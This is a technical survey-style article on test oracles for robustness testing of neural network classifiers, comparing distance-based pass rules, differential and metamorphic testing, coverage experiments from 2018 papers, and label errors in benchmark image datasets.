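# Test oracles for robustness testing of neural networks: judging a test input by its distance from correctly labelled data

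## Why neural network tests need an oracle

A test oracle is any procedure that decides whether a system's output on a test is correct. Every software test needs one. A tester who runs a tax calculator on a salary of 40,000 needs a trustworthy figure to compare with the result, perhaps from the published tax tables or a calculation by hand. That figure is easy to get because somebody wrote down the tax rules before the programmer wrote the code. Those rules are the program's specification, and they supply the oracle.

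Many programs have no specification detailed enough to determine whether an output is correct. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe it as the challenge of distinguishing the desired output for a given input from a potentially incorrect one. They also treat it as a bottleneck. A computer can generate and run tests unattended, but without an automatic oracle a person still has to check every output.

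The problem is acute for neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program reproduces the answers in a collection of examples. Nobody writes the rules, and they would be hard to write. No document defines a handwritten 7 in terms of the brightness of individual pixels, and an engineer who had such a definition would have little need for the network. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), a study of networks that steer cars, makes the same point about driving, where a full specification would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver.

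The remaining standard is human judgement. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) defines a network as correct if F̂(x) = F(x) for every input x, where F̂ is the function the network computes and F gives each input the label a perfect human observer would give it. Nobody can check this, because a person would have to judge every input to find F(x), and even a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness can take about 10^1888 different forms.

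### Classifiers and distances

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, represented as a vector of numbers, and returns a label. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels and so becomes a vector of 784 numbers, which testers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The label is one of the ten digits. In a neural network, the vector passes through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights and adds up the products and a constant. In the most common design, it then replaces a negative total with zero. The last layer has one neuron for each class, and the predicted label is the class whose neuron has the largest value. The true label is the class that a competent human would assign.

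A classifier built this way returns a label for every vector of the right length, whether it represents a clear 7, a half-erased 7 or random static. The output doesn't show whether the input is valid, meaning that people can recognise it. A tester who generates new images therefore has to check that they are valid as well as test the network.

Much of the testing literature also needs a way to say how far apart two inputs are. The usual tool is a norm, a rule that turns the difference between two inputs into one number. Take two images of four pixels each, (0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9) and (0.32, 0.2, 0.8, 0.7). The first pixel differs by 0.22, the last by 0.2, and the middle two not at all. Four norms are in common use, and they give four distances for this one pair:

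| Norm | What it measures | Computation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many pixels differ | count of non-zero differences | 2 |
| L1 | the total difference | 0.22 + 0 + 0 + 0.2 | 0.42 |
| L2 | straight-line distance | √(0.22² + 0.2²) = √0.0884 | about 0.30 |
| L-infinity | the largest difference in any one pixel | max(0.22, 0, 0, 0.2) | 0.22 |

L1 and L2 are the p = 1 and p = 2 cases of one formula, which raises the absolute value of each difference to the power p, adds the results, and takes the p-th root. L-infinity is the limit of that formula as p grows. L0 counts the nonzero differences. It is called a norm but isn't one, because doubling every difference would double a norm but doesn't change the count.

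The choice of norm matters a good deal for larger images. Brightening all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 moves it 0.1 in L-infinity, 2.8 in L2 and 78.4 in L1. Turning a single pixel from black to white moves it 1 in all three. The single-pixel change is therefore the larger of the two in L-infinity but much the smaller in L1. None of these norms depends on what the picture shows.

### The fault that robustness testing looks for

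Small changes to an input can cause a neural network to make large errors. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a network that steers a car. The network correctly turned left on a photograph of a bend, but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same photograph. Such inputs are called adversarial examples, and in many of them the change is too small for a person to notice.

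Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, define an adversarial example partly by human judgement. Given an input x that the network and a human label alike, a second input x′ is an adversarial example if it lies within a set distance of x and the human gives it the same label as x, but the network gives it a different one. Despite the name, rain or a dirty lens could produce such an input without an attacker.

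A computer can check two of these conditions by itself, by measuring the distance and running the network on both inputs. Checking the condition on the human's label is still an oracle problem, because x′ is a new image that nobody has looked at.

Local robustness is a related idea that does not involve human judgement. A network is locally robust at x, for a given norm and distance, if it assigns the same label to every input within that distance of x. This definition requires the predicted label to stay constant whether or not the true label does. If the neighbourhood includes a picture of a different digit, a perfectly accurate classifier would not be locally robust there. The two ideas coincide only where the true label is also constant.

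### Substitutes for the missing answer

The most direct remedy is to have people label the test inputs. Pei and colleagues describe the standard practice as collecting as much real data as possible and labelling it by hand, and ImageNet contains more than ten million photographs labelled this way. Hand labelling works less well for generated tests. Tian and colleagues made 70,000 synthetic images from 1,000 photographs for one experiment. At five seconds an image, a person would need about 97 hours to label them, and each new batch would also need labelling. Some tasks are slow even for experts. A security professional often cannot tell whether a program file is malicious without running it. Labelling is still a lot of work, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes a line of research on picking out the few test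 inputs most worth labelling.

Another remedy is to compare several networks built for the same task, a method known as differential testing. Testers had long used it on C compilers and PDF viewers, and Pei and colleagues brought it to neural networks in their tool DeepXplore. The tool starts from an unlabelled image that all the networks assign to the same class, c. It picks one network and alters the image step by step to lower that network's score for c while keeping the others' scores up. It also favours images that activate neurons no earlier test had activated. It stops when the networks disagree. Since an image of a digit has one correct label, at least one network must then be wrong, and no human has to supply the label. Starting from 2,000 images or files for each of fifteen networks, the search produced between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network, at an average of about one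 a second on a laptop.

The method needs at least two networks and cannot detect a mistake that all of them share. Pei and colleagues thought shared mistakes unlikely because most networks are built and trained independently by separate teams. Their own experiments give little reassurance, since the three MNIST networks they compared were variants of one design trained on the same 60,000 images. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) observed that the method missed wrong outputs when all the networks agreed on them, and reported some correct outputs as faults. They give no counts, so it is unclear how often these errors occur. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022), a comparison of testing techniques, points out that even when the method correctly reports a fault, it does not identify which network is wrong. With three or more networks, a majority vote can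 suggest an answer.

Metamorphic testing needs only one network. The tester gives up on knowing the right output for any single input and instead states how the outputs for two related inputs ought to compare. *DeepRoad* (2018), another study of driving networks, illustrates this with a program that computes sines. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234, but does know that sin(−x) = −sin(x), and can run the program on 1.234 and on −1.234 to see whether the results obey the rule. Such a rule is a metamorphic relation. In general form it reads

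p(g(x)) = h(p(x)) for every input x,

where p is the program, g a transformation of the input, and h the matching transformation of the output. For the sine rule, g and h both reverse the sign.

With images, h usually leaves the output unchanged, because the tester picks a transformation that should not affect the correct answer. Tian and colleagues added fog and rain to road photographs, blurred them, changed their brightness and tilted them slightly, and expected the steering angle to stay the same. A car can safely steer a little to either side of a given angle, so they did not require exact equality. They allowed the network's squared error on an altered image, measured against the human driver's angle for the original, to reach λ times its average squared error on unaltered images. The tester chooses λ, and lowering it catches more real faults but also raises more false alarms. For simple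 changes such as blur and brightness, with the other settings fixed, the tool reported 23,391 faults at λ = 1, 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10.

At λ = 5 the tool reported 6,339 faults across three networks. The researchers inspected them by eye and judged 130, about 2 per cent, to be false alarms. This low rate depends on their own reading of the pictures and does not account for faults the tool missed. They also found that some transformations break the relation. After a rotation of 30 degrees, the correct steering angle depends on what the picture now shows, so the old angle cannot be used to check the network's output. They therefore dropped any simple transformation on which the network's average error rose too far above its error on the originals. This filter removes bad relations, but it would also remove a harmless transformation that the network handled badly on most images, which is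 a weakness a tester would want to find.

### Closeness to labelled data

The remaining substitute, which became common in robustness testing, relies on inputs whose labels are already known. If a generated image is close enough to a correctly labelled one, the tester assumes that both have the same true label, and the network fails the test if it labels them differently. This is called a robustness oracle. The labelled image is the reference input, and the largest distance that still counts as close is the threshold, b. Sun and colleagues call this approach a "pragmatic compromise" and offer it as a substitute for the human observer they cannot consult on every image.

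A distance-based oracle is attractive mostly for practical reasons. It needs no second network and no list of transformations written by someone who knows the task, only a subtraction, a norm and a comparison of two labels. It also suits most test generators, which work by altering existing images. One of the two generators that Sun and colleagues used already searched for the new input with the smallest L-infinity distance from the old one, so the oracle could use that distance without further computation. The oracle also fitted earlier research on adversarial examples, which had kept changes tiny because, as Pei and colleagues note, any visible change would have required a manual check. By the time Huang and colleagues wrote their survey, every testing approach they covered related to local robustness, and the only oracle they defined was distance-based.

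This oracle is itself a metamorphic relation. The output transformation h again does nothing, and the input transformation g is "any change smaller than b". DeepTest's relations instead use real-world changes such as fog and rain, and anyone who drives can say whether fog moves the road. "Any change smaller than b" has no such real-world meaning. It includes sensor noise and a faint shadow, but also the few strokes of grey that would close the top of a 4 and make it a 9, provided they fall under the threshold. Unlike sin(−x) = −sin(x), which is a theorem, the claim that no change smaller than b alters the true label is a factual claim about a particular set of images, norm and value of b, and it may be false.

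## How the pass criterion reaches a verdict

Two papers from 2018, by overlapping teams, turned closeness to labelled data into an explicit pass criterion. Both teams wanted to generate inputs that exercise as many of a network's neurons as possible and count the faults those inputs exposed, so they needed a rule for pass and fail. The two papers' rules can give opposite verdicts on the same test, and neither rule compares the network's answer with the label the tester already knows.

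### Two definitions

In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun and colleagues start with a finite set X of correctly labelled inputs. A test input x′ passes if X contains at least one reference x with

‖x − x′‖ ≤ b and F̂(x′) = F̂(x).

The bars denote distance under the norm the tester has chosen, and F̂ is again the function the network computes. An input passes if at least one reference within distance b agrees, however many others disagree, so we can call this the any-reference rule.

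The definition covers only passing, so a literal reading does not distinguish between two kinds of input that do not pass. If an input is far from every reference, the tester learns nothing about the network from it. If an input has close references but they all have a different predicted label from its own, the tester has reason to suspect a fault.

*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applies a method from conventional software testing to neural networks. Concolic testing alternates between running a program on a concrete input and solving equations that describe the program, to find an input that would make it behave differently. The paper's pass criterion checks distance and label in separate steps. The first step checks that the set O of references contains some t within distance b of the test input t′, that is, ‖t − t′‖ ≤ b. The paper calls such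 an input "valid", but "in range" is a safer term because the step measures only distance, and a perfectly readable digit can fail it. The second step, the nearest-reference rule, passes the test if the network gives t′ the same label as the reference nearest to it.

Both rules fit into one procedure with three outcomes, and they differ only in which references count as witnesses:

```
judge(x′):
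    near = all references x with distance(x, x′) ≤ b
    if near is empty:
        return OUT OF RANGE

    any-reference rule:      witnesses = near
    nearest-reference rule:  witnesses = the member of near closest to x′

    if the network gives x′ the same label as some x in witnesses:
        return PASS
    return FAIL
```

The rules can give different verdicts only when x′ is within range of references that the network puts in different classes.

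### One test, two verdicts

The four-pixel images from the previous section illustrate this. Let A = (0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9) be a reference that the network correctly labels "one", and let (0.32, 0.2, 0.8, 0.7) be the test input, which it also labels "one". Let B = (0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 0.5) be a second, new reference, which it correctly labels "seven".

| Reference | Predicted label | Difference in first pixel | Difference in last pixel | L-infinity distance to the test input |
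|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| B | seven | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

B is slightly nearer. The verdict now depends on the rule and on b:

| Threshold b | References in range | Any-reference rule | Nearest-reference rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | none | out of range | out of range |
| 0.21 | B | fail | fail |
| 0.25 | A and B | pass | fail |

At b = 0.25, the test passes under the any-reference rule because the network's prediction matches A's label, and fails under the nearest-reference rule because the prediction differs from B's label. The correct verdict depends on whether a person would read the test image as a one or a seven, and the calculation does not determine this.

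In the middle row, raising b from 0.21 to 0.25 changes the any-reference verdict from fail to pass, because the larger radius brings in a reference that agrees. Under that rule, raising b can turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse, so a tester who raises b to admit more tests also makes them easier to pass. Under the nearest-reference rule, b only determines whether a test gets a verdict. Once a test is in range, raising b further doesn't change its nearest reference or its verdict.

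The nearest-reference rule requires a single nearest reference and includes no way to break a tie. In L0, for example, A and B tie because each differs from the test input in two pixels. Ties are rare when distances are decimal fractions but common in L0, where every distance is a whole number, so a tester who uses L0 has to add a tie-breaking rule.

The same example shows a conflict in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*. Besides its pass rule, the paper defines an adversarial example as a pair of close inputs to which the network gives different labels. At b = 0.25 the test input and B are such a pair, yet the test passes. The 2019 journal version, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* by Sun, Huang and colleagues, adds that one member of the pair must come from the training or validation data. This excludes pairs of generated images without known labels, but the conflict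 remains because B could be a training image. The paper reports the share of adversarial pairs in its experiments, not the share of tests that fail the pass rule.

### Agreement with a prediction, or with the truth

Both rules compare one prediction with another, and neither uses F, the function that gives each input its true label. They therefore check whether the network is consistent, which amounts to correctness only if the network was right about the reference.

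Suppose the network misreads B, the "seven", as "one". At b = 0.21 only B is in range. The network also labels the test input "one", so the test passes under both rules. If the test image really is a seven, the test has passed because the network made the same mistake on both images. If the network had correctly read the test image as a seven, the test would have failed.

The remedy is to compare the network's answer on the test input with the true label of the reference:

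F̂(x′) = F(x) in place of F̂(x′) = F̂(x).

Using F(x) needs no extra labelling, because it is the known label that made x a reference (assuming that label is right). The 2018 papers could be read generously as describing this comparison. Both refer to references with correct labels or a correct classification, and if that means inputs the network itself classifies correctly, the two comparisons are the same. But the concolic paper gives the training dataset as its example of such a set, and a network can misclassify some of its own training images.

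Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found the same ambiguity across research on adversarial examples. Authors agreed that an attack succeeds when the network's answer on x′ differs from the expected answer, but they disagreed about what to expect. The paper sorts the definitions into three:

- **Prediction change:** the answer on x′ differs from the network's answer on x, or F̂(x′) ≠ F̂(x).
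- **Corrupted instance:** the answer on x′ differs from the true label of x, or F̂(x′) ≠ F(x).
- **Error region:** the answer on x′ differs from the true label of x′, or F̂(x′) ≠ F(x′).

Only the last form guarantees that the network has made a mistake on the input it was given, so Diochnos and colleagues recommend it as the default. Testers usually cannot apply it because they normally have no label for the altered input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out this problem and adopts the corrupted-instance form instead.

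All three definitions identify the same failures if two assumptions hold. The first, which Diochnos and colleagues call initial correctness, is that the network labels x correctly. The second, truth proximity, is that x and x′ have the same true label. The 2018 pass rules need both assumptions, while the corrected rule needs only truth proximity. The table shows five cases, each with a single reference in range whose true label is "seven".

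| Network's label for the reference | True label of the test input | Network's label for the test input | Verdict from comparing predictions | Verdict from the reference's true label | Is the network right about the test input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seven | seven | one | fail | fail | no |
| one | seven | one | pass | fail | no |
| one | seven | seven | fail | pass | yes |
| seven | one | one | fail | fail | yes |
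| seven | one | seven | pass | pass | no |

Comparing the network's answer with the true label of the reference corrects the verdicts in the second and third rows. The verdicts in the last two rows stay wrong because the change to the image has turned a seven into a one. Whichever comparison the tester uses, the network fails if it correctly answers "one" and passes if it answers "seven".

The definitions can also give different measures of how robust a classifier is. Diochnos and colleagues compared them on a simple kind of classifier, a rule that answers "yes" when certain bits in a string are all 1, and found that they sometimes gave significantly different bounds. For example, if the learned rule is identical to the true one, it makes no error on any string, so no change can push an input into its error region. Yet flipping one required bit from 1 to 0 changes a "yes" to a "no", which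 counts as a failure under both of the other definitions.

The harm done by comparing a neural network's predictions depends mostly on the network's accuracy. The MNIST networks in the first 2018 paper scored at least 97.0 per cent on validation images, so at most 3 in 100 of those images would have been misleading references. Such references can be more common on harder tasks. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) tested a network that was 74 per cent accurate on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. At that accuracy, about 2,600 of 10,000 test images would have been references that the network gets wrong.

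Vekariya and colleagues avoided this by starting only from images the network classified correctly. They argued that misclassified images were already known failures and so were not useful starting points. The argument has a formal counterpart in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021), which splits the corrupted-instance error around a labelled point into two parts. Either the network mislabels the point itself, or it gives some nearby input a different label from the point's. Ordinary accuracy testing already finds the first error, and robustness tests are meant to find the second. Removing misclassified references leaves only the second and makes it harmless to compare predictions.

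### Before, during or after the search

A tester can generate the inputs first and judge them afterwards, or use the verdict to guide the generator's search. The choice affects what the failure rate means.

The concolic method first generates an input to activate a neuron that no earlier test activated, and only then applies the pass criterion. Sun and colleagues present this "clean separation" as an advantage of their tool, DeepConcolic, over rivals that use the oracle to guide their search. DeepXplore, for example, alters an image so that networks will give different outputs for it. The results from such a tool show how often its search succeeded. If a generator tries a million changes and keeps only the one that the network misclassifies, its output consists entirely of failures even when the network is right about nearly all nearby inputs.

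DeepConcolic separates test generation more cleanly from the pass rule than from the range check. When the tool solves its equations for a new input, it also minimises the distance from the old one. It then checks that distance against b within the generation loop. If the input is out of range, the tool leaves it out of the test suite and tries again until it uses up its allotted computing time. Agreement between labels does not affect which inputs become tests.

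The tool as later released also departs from the published rule by measuring distance from the input that the search altered, rather than from the nearest reference. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes an oracle that rejects x′ if it lies more than a set distance, by default 1/4, from x, the input altered to produce it. The oracle then compares the network's labels for x and x′. The user can also switch on a filter for implausible inputs. Not having to find the nearest reference saves a lot of arithmetic, since comparing a single MNIST test input with all 60,000 training images takes about 47 million subtractions, while comparing it with x takes 784.

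When the change is small, a test input's parent is usually the nearest reference, but the parent may not be a reference. DeepConcolic starts from images that the network classifies correctly, then alters both those seeds and the tests it has already generated. If the tool measures distance from the immediate parent, as the tutorial's notation suggests, two successive changes of 0.2 can each pass the check and leave the final image 0.4 from the nearest labelled image.

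The tutorial includes sample runs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. One run began with a single picture and changed as few pixels as possible at each step. After 100 attempts it had produced 92 tests, of which the tool marked 4 as adversarial and the rest as passed. The share of neurons the tests had activated rose from 36 to 57 per cent. Another run, using L-infinity, made ten tests and found no failures. These runs demonstrate the software, but they are too short to reveal much about the network.

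### What the 2018 experiments measured

The 2018 papers used their pass rules mainly to find out whether coverage was a good guide for generating tests. Neuron coverage, the simplest measure, is the proportion of a network's hidden neurons whose output is above zero for at least one test. It imitates statement coverage, which software engineers use to measure the proportion of an ordinary program's statements that the tests execute.

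In the concolic paper, Sun and colleagues tested one network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour pictures of ten kinds of object. They counted a failing test only if it lay within 0.3 in L-infinity or 100 pixels in L0. They used neuron coverage and two stricter criteria. Sign-sign coverage requires pairs of inputs in which switching one neuron on or off also switches a neuron in the next layer, while the other neurons in the first neuron's layer stay as they were. Boundary coverage requires neuron values above a set upper bound or below a set lower one. The table gives the share of generated tests that failed.

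| Coverage criterion | MNIST, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | MNIST, L0 | CIFAR-10, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | not run | not run |
| Boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

Under neuron coverage, which network fails more often depends on the norm. The MNIST network fails almost 18 times as often as the CIFAR-10 network in L-infinity, but the CIFAR-10 network fails more than ten times as often as the MNIST network in L0. Results for only one norm could therefore mislead a reader about which network is more robust. Under boundary coverage, the CIFAR-10 network does worse in both norms.

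Sun and colleagues concluded that researchers should examine coverage criteria under several distance measures. That is sound advice, but the experiment cannot show that the norm alone caused the reversal. The two thresholds are not equivalent. A limit of 0.3 in L-infinity lets every pixel move by almost a third of its range, whereas a limit of 100 pixels in L0 lets only about 13 per cent of an MNIST image or 10 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image change, but by any amount. The researchers also generated the tests differently, using linear programming for L-infinity and another optimisation method for L0.

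Some of the failures are hard to dispute because no person would see a different digit after the change. Under neuron coverage, the closest failing tests differed from a reference by the smallest change the image format allows, which is 1/255 of the brightness range in L-infinity or a single pixel in L0. Other failing tests differed by more, up to the limit of 0.3, and the paper reports no human check of what those images showed. The percentages therefore measure how many tests failed the rule, and the share of real mistakes could be lower.

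Coverage was a poor predictor of failures. In a separate comparison with DeepXplore, DeepConcolic reached neuron coverage of 97.60 per cent on MNIST with L-infinity and 95.91 per cent with L0. The corresponding shares of failing tests were much further apart, at 13.93 and 0.53 per cent.

#### Ten networks for one task

In the other 2018 paper, Sun and colleagues trained ten different networks to classify MNIST digits, each with three to five hidden layers, and generated tests for each network under four coverage criteria. All four criteria concern pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. They differ in whether each neuron must switch on or off (a sign change) or only change its value by a certain amount.

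| Change required in the earlier neuron, then the later one | Coverage reached | Adversarial share, lowest network | Adversarial share, highest network | Mean of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, sign | 86.7–100% | 5.8% | 18.9% | 9.8% |
| Value, sign | 99.1–100% | 5.0% | 15.8% | 8.3% |
| Sign, value | 98.3–100% | 2.4% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Value, value | 93.9–100% | 4.5% | 21.1% | 10.2% |

A share of 10 or 20 per cent is not an error rate in the usual sense, so it is not directly comparable with the results on ordinary validation images, where all ten networks were at least 97 per cent accurate. The generator chose its inputs for their effect on particular neurons, and users of the classifier would not supply such images in those proportions. The table also does not give a failure rate at any particular threshold, because the paper states no fixed b for this experiment and instead plots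 how the adversarial examples are distributed by distance.

Without a distance threshold, a high share of adversarial examples can come from large changes to the inputs. On VGG16, a much bigger network for classifying photographs, 10.5 to 14.6 per cent of the tests for sign-sign coverage were adversarial. For tests that pushed neurons past their usual range, the share was 22.7 per cent, but they found more adversarial examples by moving much further from the original photographs. The average L-infinity distance of those examples was 3.49.

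Comparisons between networks seem more informative than the absolute figures. The smallest of the ten MNIST networks, with 152 hidden neurons, had the highest adversarial share under all four criteria, and the largest, with 378, had the lowest under three of them. Ten networks are too few to establish a trend, but the journal version contains a more direct check. Sun and colleagues trained two further networks of a type suited to images, one with 14,208 hidden neurons and one with 1,536. They tested both on the same task under sign-sign coverage, with the same norm and generator. The larger network had an adversarial share of about 1.6 per cent and the smaller about 7.6 per cent. They then attacked both with an established method for making adversarial examples, and the smaller network again did worse.

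The choice of test generator can affect the failure percentage more than anything else. The concolic paper reports that 0.36 per cent of tests for sign-sign coverage failed on CIFAR-10, while the journal version reports 84.36 per cent adversarial examples for the same criterion and dataset. The two papers used different networks, but they also generated tests differently. The journal version's search begins with a step borrowed from an adversarial attack and follows the network's gradient, which shows how to alter each pixel to change the output fastest. A failure percentage therefore means little unless the generator is named with it.

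The journal version also weakened the case for neuron coverage. Sun and colleagues measured the coverage achieved by ordinary validation images, starting with only zeros and adding one digit at a time until all ten were included. Zeros alone activated more than 90 per cent of the neurons in each of the ten networks, so a test suite can score highly on neuron coverage even if it contains only one of the ten digits. Sign-sign coverage rose steadily as digits were added, which makes it a better indicator of variety.

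### How current generators use the criterion

The tools have changed a good deal since the experiments of 2018, but the comparison at the centre of the oracle has changed much less. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) describes LATTE, a tool that uses two trained networks, one to compress an image into a short code and the other to rebuild an image from a code. LATTE encodes a seed image, moves its code a limited distance towards that of an image from another class, and decodes the result. The hope is that small changes to codes produce more natural images than small changes to pixels. A test counts as revealing a fault if the network under test labels the new image differently from the seed. This is the prediction-change comparison of 2018, with the seed as the only reference.

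Duan and colleagues are more careful about what the verdict means. They write that such disagreements are "not interpreted as definitive semantic errors" and treat them as signs that the network's decisions are unstable. This is the right way to read a comparison between two predictions, but it leaves open the oracle's original question of whether the answer was correct. Caution is especially apt here because a tool that moves an image of a seven towards a one may eventually produce an image that really is a one. LATTE also has a second mode, in which a test reveals a fault if two networks disagree about the same image, as in differential testing.

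Distance limits are still used in several forms. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) applies them after the search, discarding candidates based on their L2 distance and a structural similarity score. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) builds the limit into generation by giving every pixel a lower and an upper bound, so the tool can bring a changed image back within them. Fuzzing means making many tests by altering existing inputs more or less at random. With each input in its pool, the tool stores an unaltered copy of the original and the original's true label, if there is one. A tester can then compare an input that has been changed many times with the original labelled image. This avoids the drift that DeepConcolic appears to allow by comparing each input with its parent.

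FuzzInsight uses the corrected comparison but sets no limit on a test's distance from the original image. Vekariya and colleagues note that earlier fuzzing tools often discarded inputs beyond a limit in L0 or L-infinity. They argue that such limits suit adversarial attacks but rule out realistic changes such as fog, rain, motion blur and different lighting, which alter most of the pixels. Their tool starts from correctly classified test images, applies such changes, and flags any result to which the network does not assign the original image's label. The claim that the true label still holds therefore depends on the choice of transformations, as it did in DeepTest. A test that increases coverage goes back into the pool for further changes, so their effects can add up.

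Neuron coverage is also slow. In the FuzzInsight study, the fastest of seven coverage measures took an average of about 128 minutes across four image collections to guide a run of 15,000 steps. Neuron coverage took almost nine times as long, and the tests it produced were not clearly better.

The verdicts are now also used for training. Vekariya and colleagues retrained their networks on the failing tests and reported that accuracy on failing tests held back from training rose by an average of 77.5 percentage points, while accuracy on the original test images fell by only 0.37 points. The gain is large partly because the collection included only tests that the original network had got wrong, so accuracy on them began at or near zero. The labels used for retraining and for scoring both came from the original images. If fog had made a traffic sign unreadable, the network would have learned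 to name the sign anyway, and this would have counted as an improvement.

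## The reference inputs and their labels

Every verdict of a robustness oracle depends on the label someone gave to a different image, called the reference. In the concolic paper, Sun and colleagues describe the references as inputs "for which we assume to have a correct classification". Researchers have since measured how often this assumption fails by auditing the labels of several popular image collections.

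### Training images or held-out images

Developers usually divide a labelled dataset into a training set, which they use to fit the network's weights, and a test set, which they use to measure accuracy on images the network was not trained on. The reference inputs can come from either set.

Training sets are usually larger than test sets (60,000 images against 10,000 in MNIST), so with training images as references, more test inputs are close enough to a labelled image to be judged. But the network performs best on training images, because training adjusted its weights to classify them correctly. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) studied three training methods meant to make networks robust. With all three, networks were much more accurate on training images than on test images, both with and without an attack. A failure rate measured around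 training images would therefore understate how often such a network fails around new ones.

Held-out images avoid this bias, but some are duplicates of training images. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, used a network to find the most similar training image for each CIFAR test image and inspected the closest pairs by eye. They found that 3.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images and 10 per cent of CIFAR-100 test images had duplicates, nearly all of them in the training set. On the test images with a duplicate in the training set, one standard network had an error rate of 0 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 2.9 per cent for CIFAR-100, compared with 5.3 and 26.1 per cent on the full test sets. *Training on test data* (2019) removed 5.98 per cent of the Fashion-MNIST test images because of duplication.

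The size of the reference set also affects the verdicts. Under the any-reference rule, adding references can turn a fail into a pass but never a pass into a fail. Under the nearest-reference rule, it can do either. Two testers with the same network, threshold and test suite can therefore report different failure rates if one uses the training images as references and the other uses the test images.

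### How many labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten datasets. For each image, they took class probabilities from a network that had not trained on that image. They compared these probabilities with the given labels to estimate how often images of one class carried the label of another, and so how many labels were wrong in total. They flagged that many images, choosing those whose given label had the lowest probability relative to the best alternative. Five crowd workers then examined each flagged image, and the label counted as an error if fewer than three agreed with it.

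| Dataset | Images | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

These rates are minimums because the workers saw only flagged images. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 unflagged images, and the experts found problems with 16 per cent of the labels. Since about 89 per cent of the images were unflagged, including these problems raises ImageNet's estimated rate from 6 per cent to nearly 20.

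In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with suggestions from image-recognition models. The original label was wrong for about 12 per cent of the images. Of these, 2,763 had one correct label, 1,387 had several, and 1,886 showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

The gap between 20 and 12 per cent comes largely from the definition of an error. When the given label and another both fitted an image, Northcutt's experts counted it as an error, whereas Volkov and colleagues counted the given label as correct. Without those images, the expert review's estimate falls to about 9 per cent. None of these audits is definitive. The annotators of 2026 were not wildlife experts, and the models' suggestions may have influenced them. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet,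 Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, compared earlier audits and found that 57.2 per cent of the validation images appeared in more than one audit, but that the audits all agreed on the label for only 33 per cent of the validation set.

A class can also be almost entirely mislabelled when the average error rate is much lower. Kisel and colleagues asked an expert to relabel four classes of small carnivore in the validation set. The original label was right for 68 per cent of the images labelled "mink", 44 per cent of those labelled "weasel" and 32 per cent of those labelled "polecat". Only one of the fifty images labelled "black-footed ferret" showed one, and most of the others showed domestic ferrets.

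MNIST, which supplied much of the evidence in the 2018 papers, is the cleanest of these collections. Testers who work with their own data usually have no audit to consult, but they can check a random sample. If 300 randomly chosen references all have correct labels, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) offers a more elaborate method and tries it on CIFAR-10 training images labelled by fallible human annotators. The method sorts the images into 40 groups, by class and by whether two further annotations support the label. As an auditor checks images, the method updates its prediction of the errors and narrows its interval for the overall error rate.

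### Images with more than one right answer

Some reference inputs are labelled correctly, but other labels would also be correct. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) shows a photograph labelled "monitor" that also contains a desk, a lamp, a mouse and a keyboard, all ImageNet classes. Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3 per cent of the ImageNet validation images should have several labels. Earlier audits put the share between 11.0 and 21.6 per cent, partly because their annotators listed fewer objects.

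If a slight change to the photograph moves the network's answer from "monitor" to "desk", the oracle reports a failure although both answers are right. The remedy is to store a set of labels L(x) for each reference and to pass the test if

F̂(x′) ∈ L(x).

Volkov and colleagues measure ordinary accuracy this way, and also accept either name where two classes mean the same thing, such as "laptop" and "notebook". The more generous rule hides the change of answer, which a tester may want to know about even when both answers are correct.

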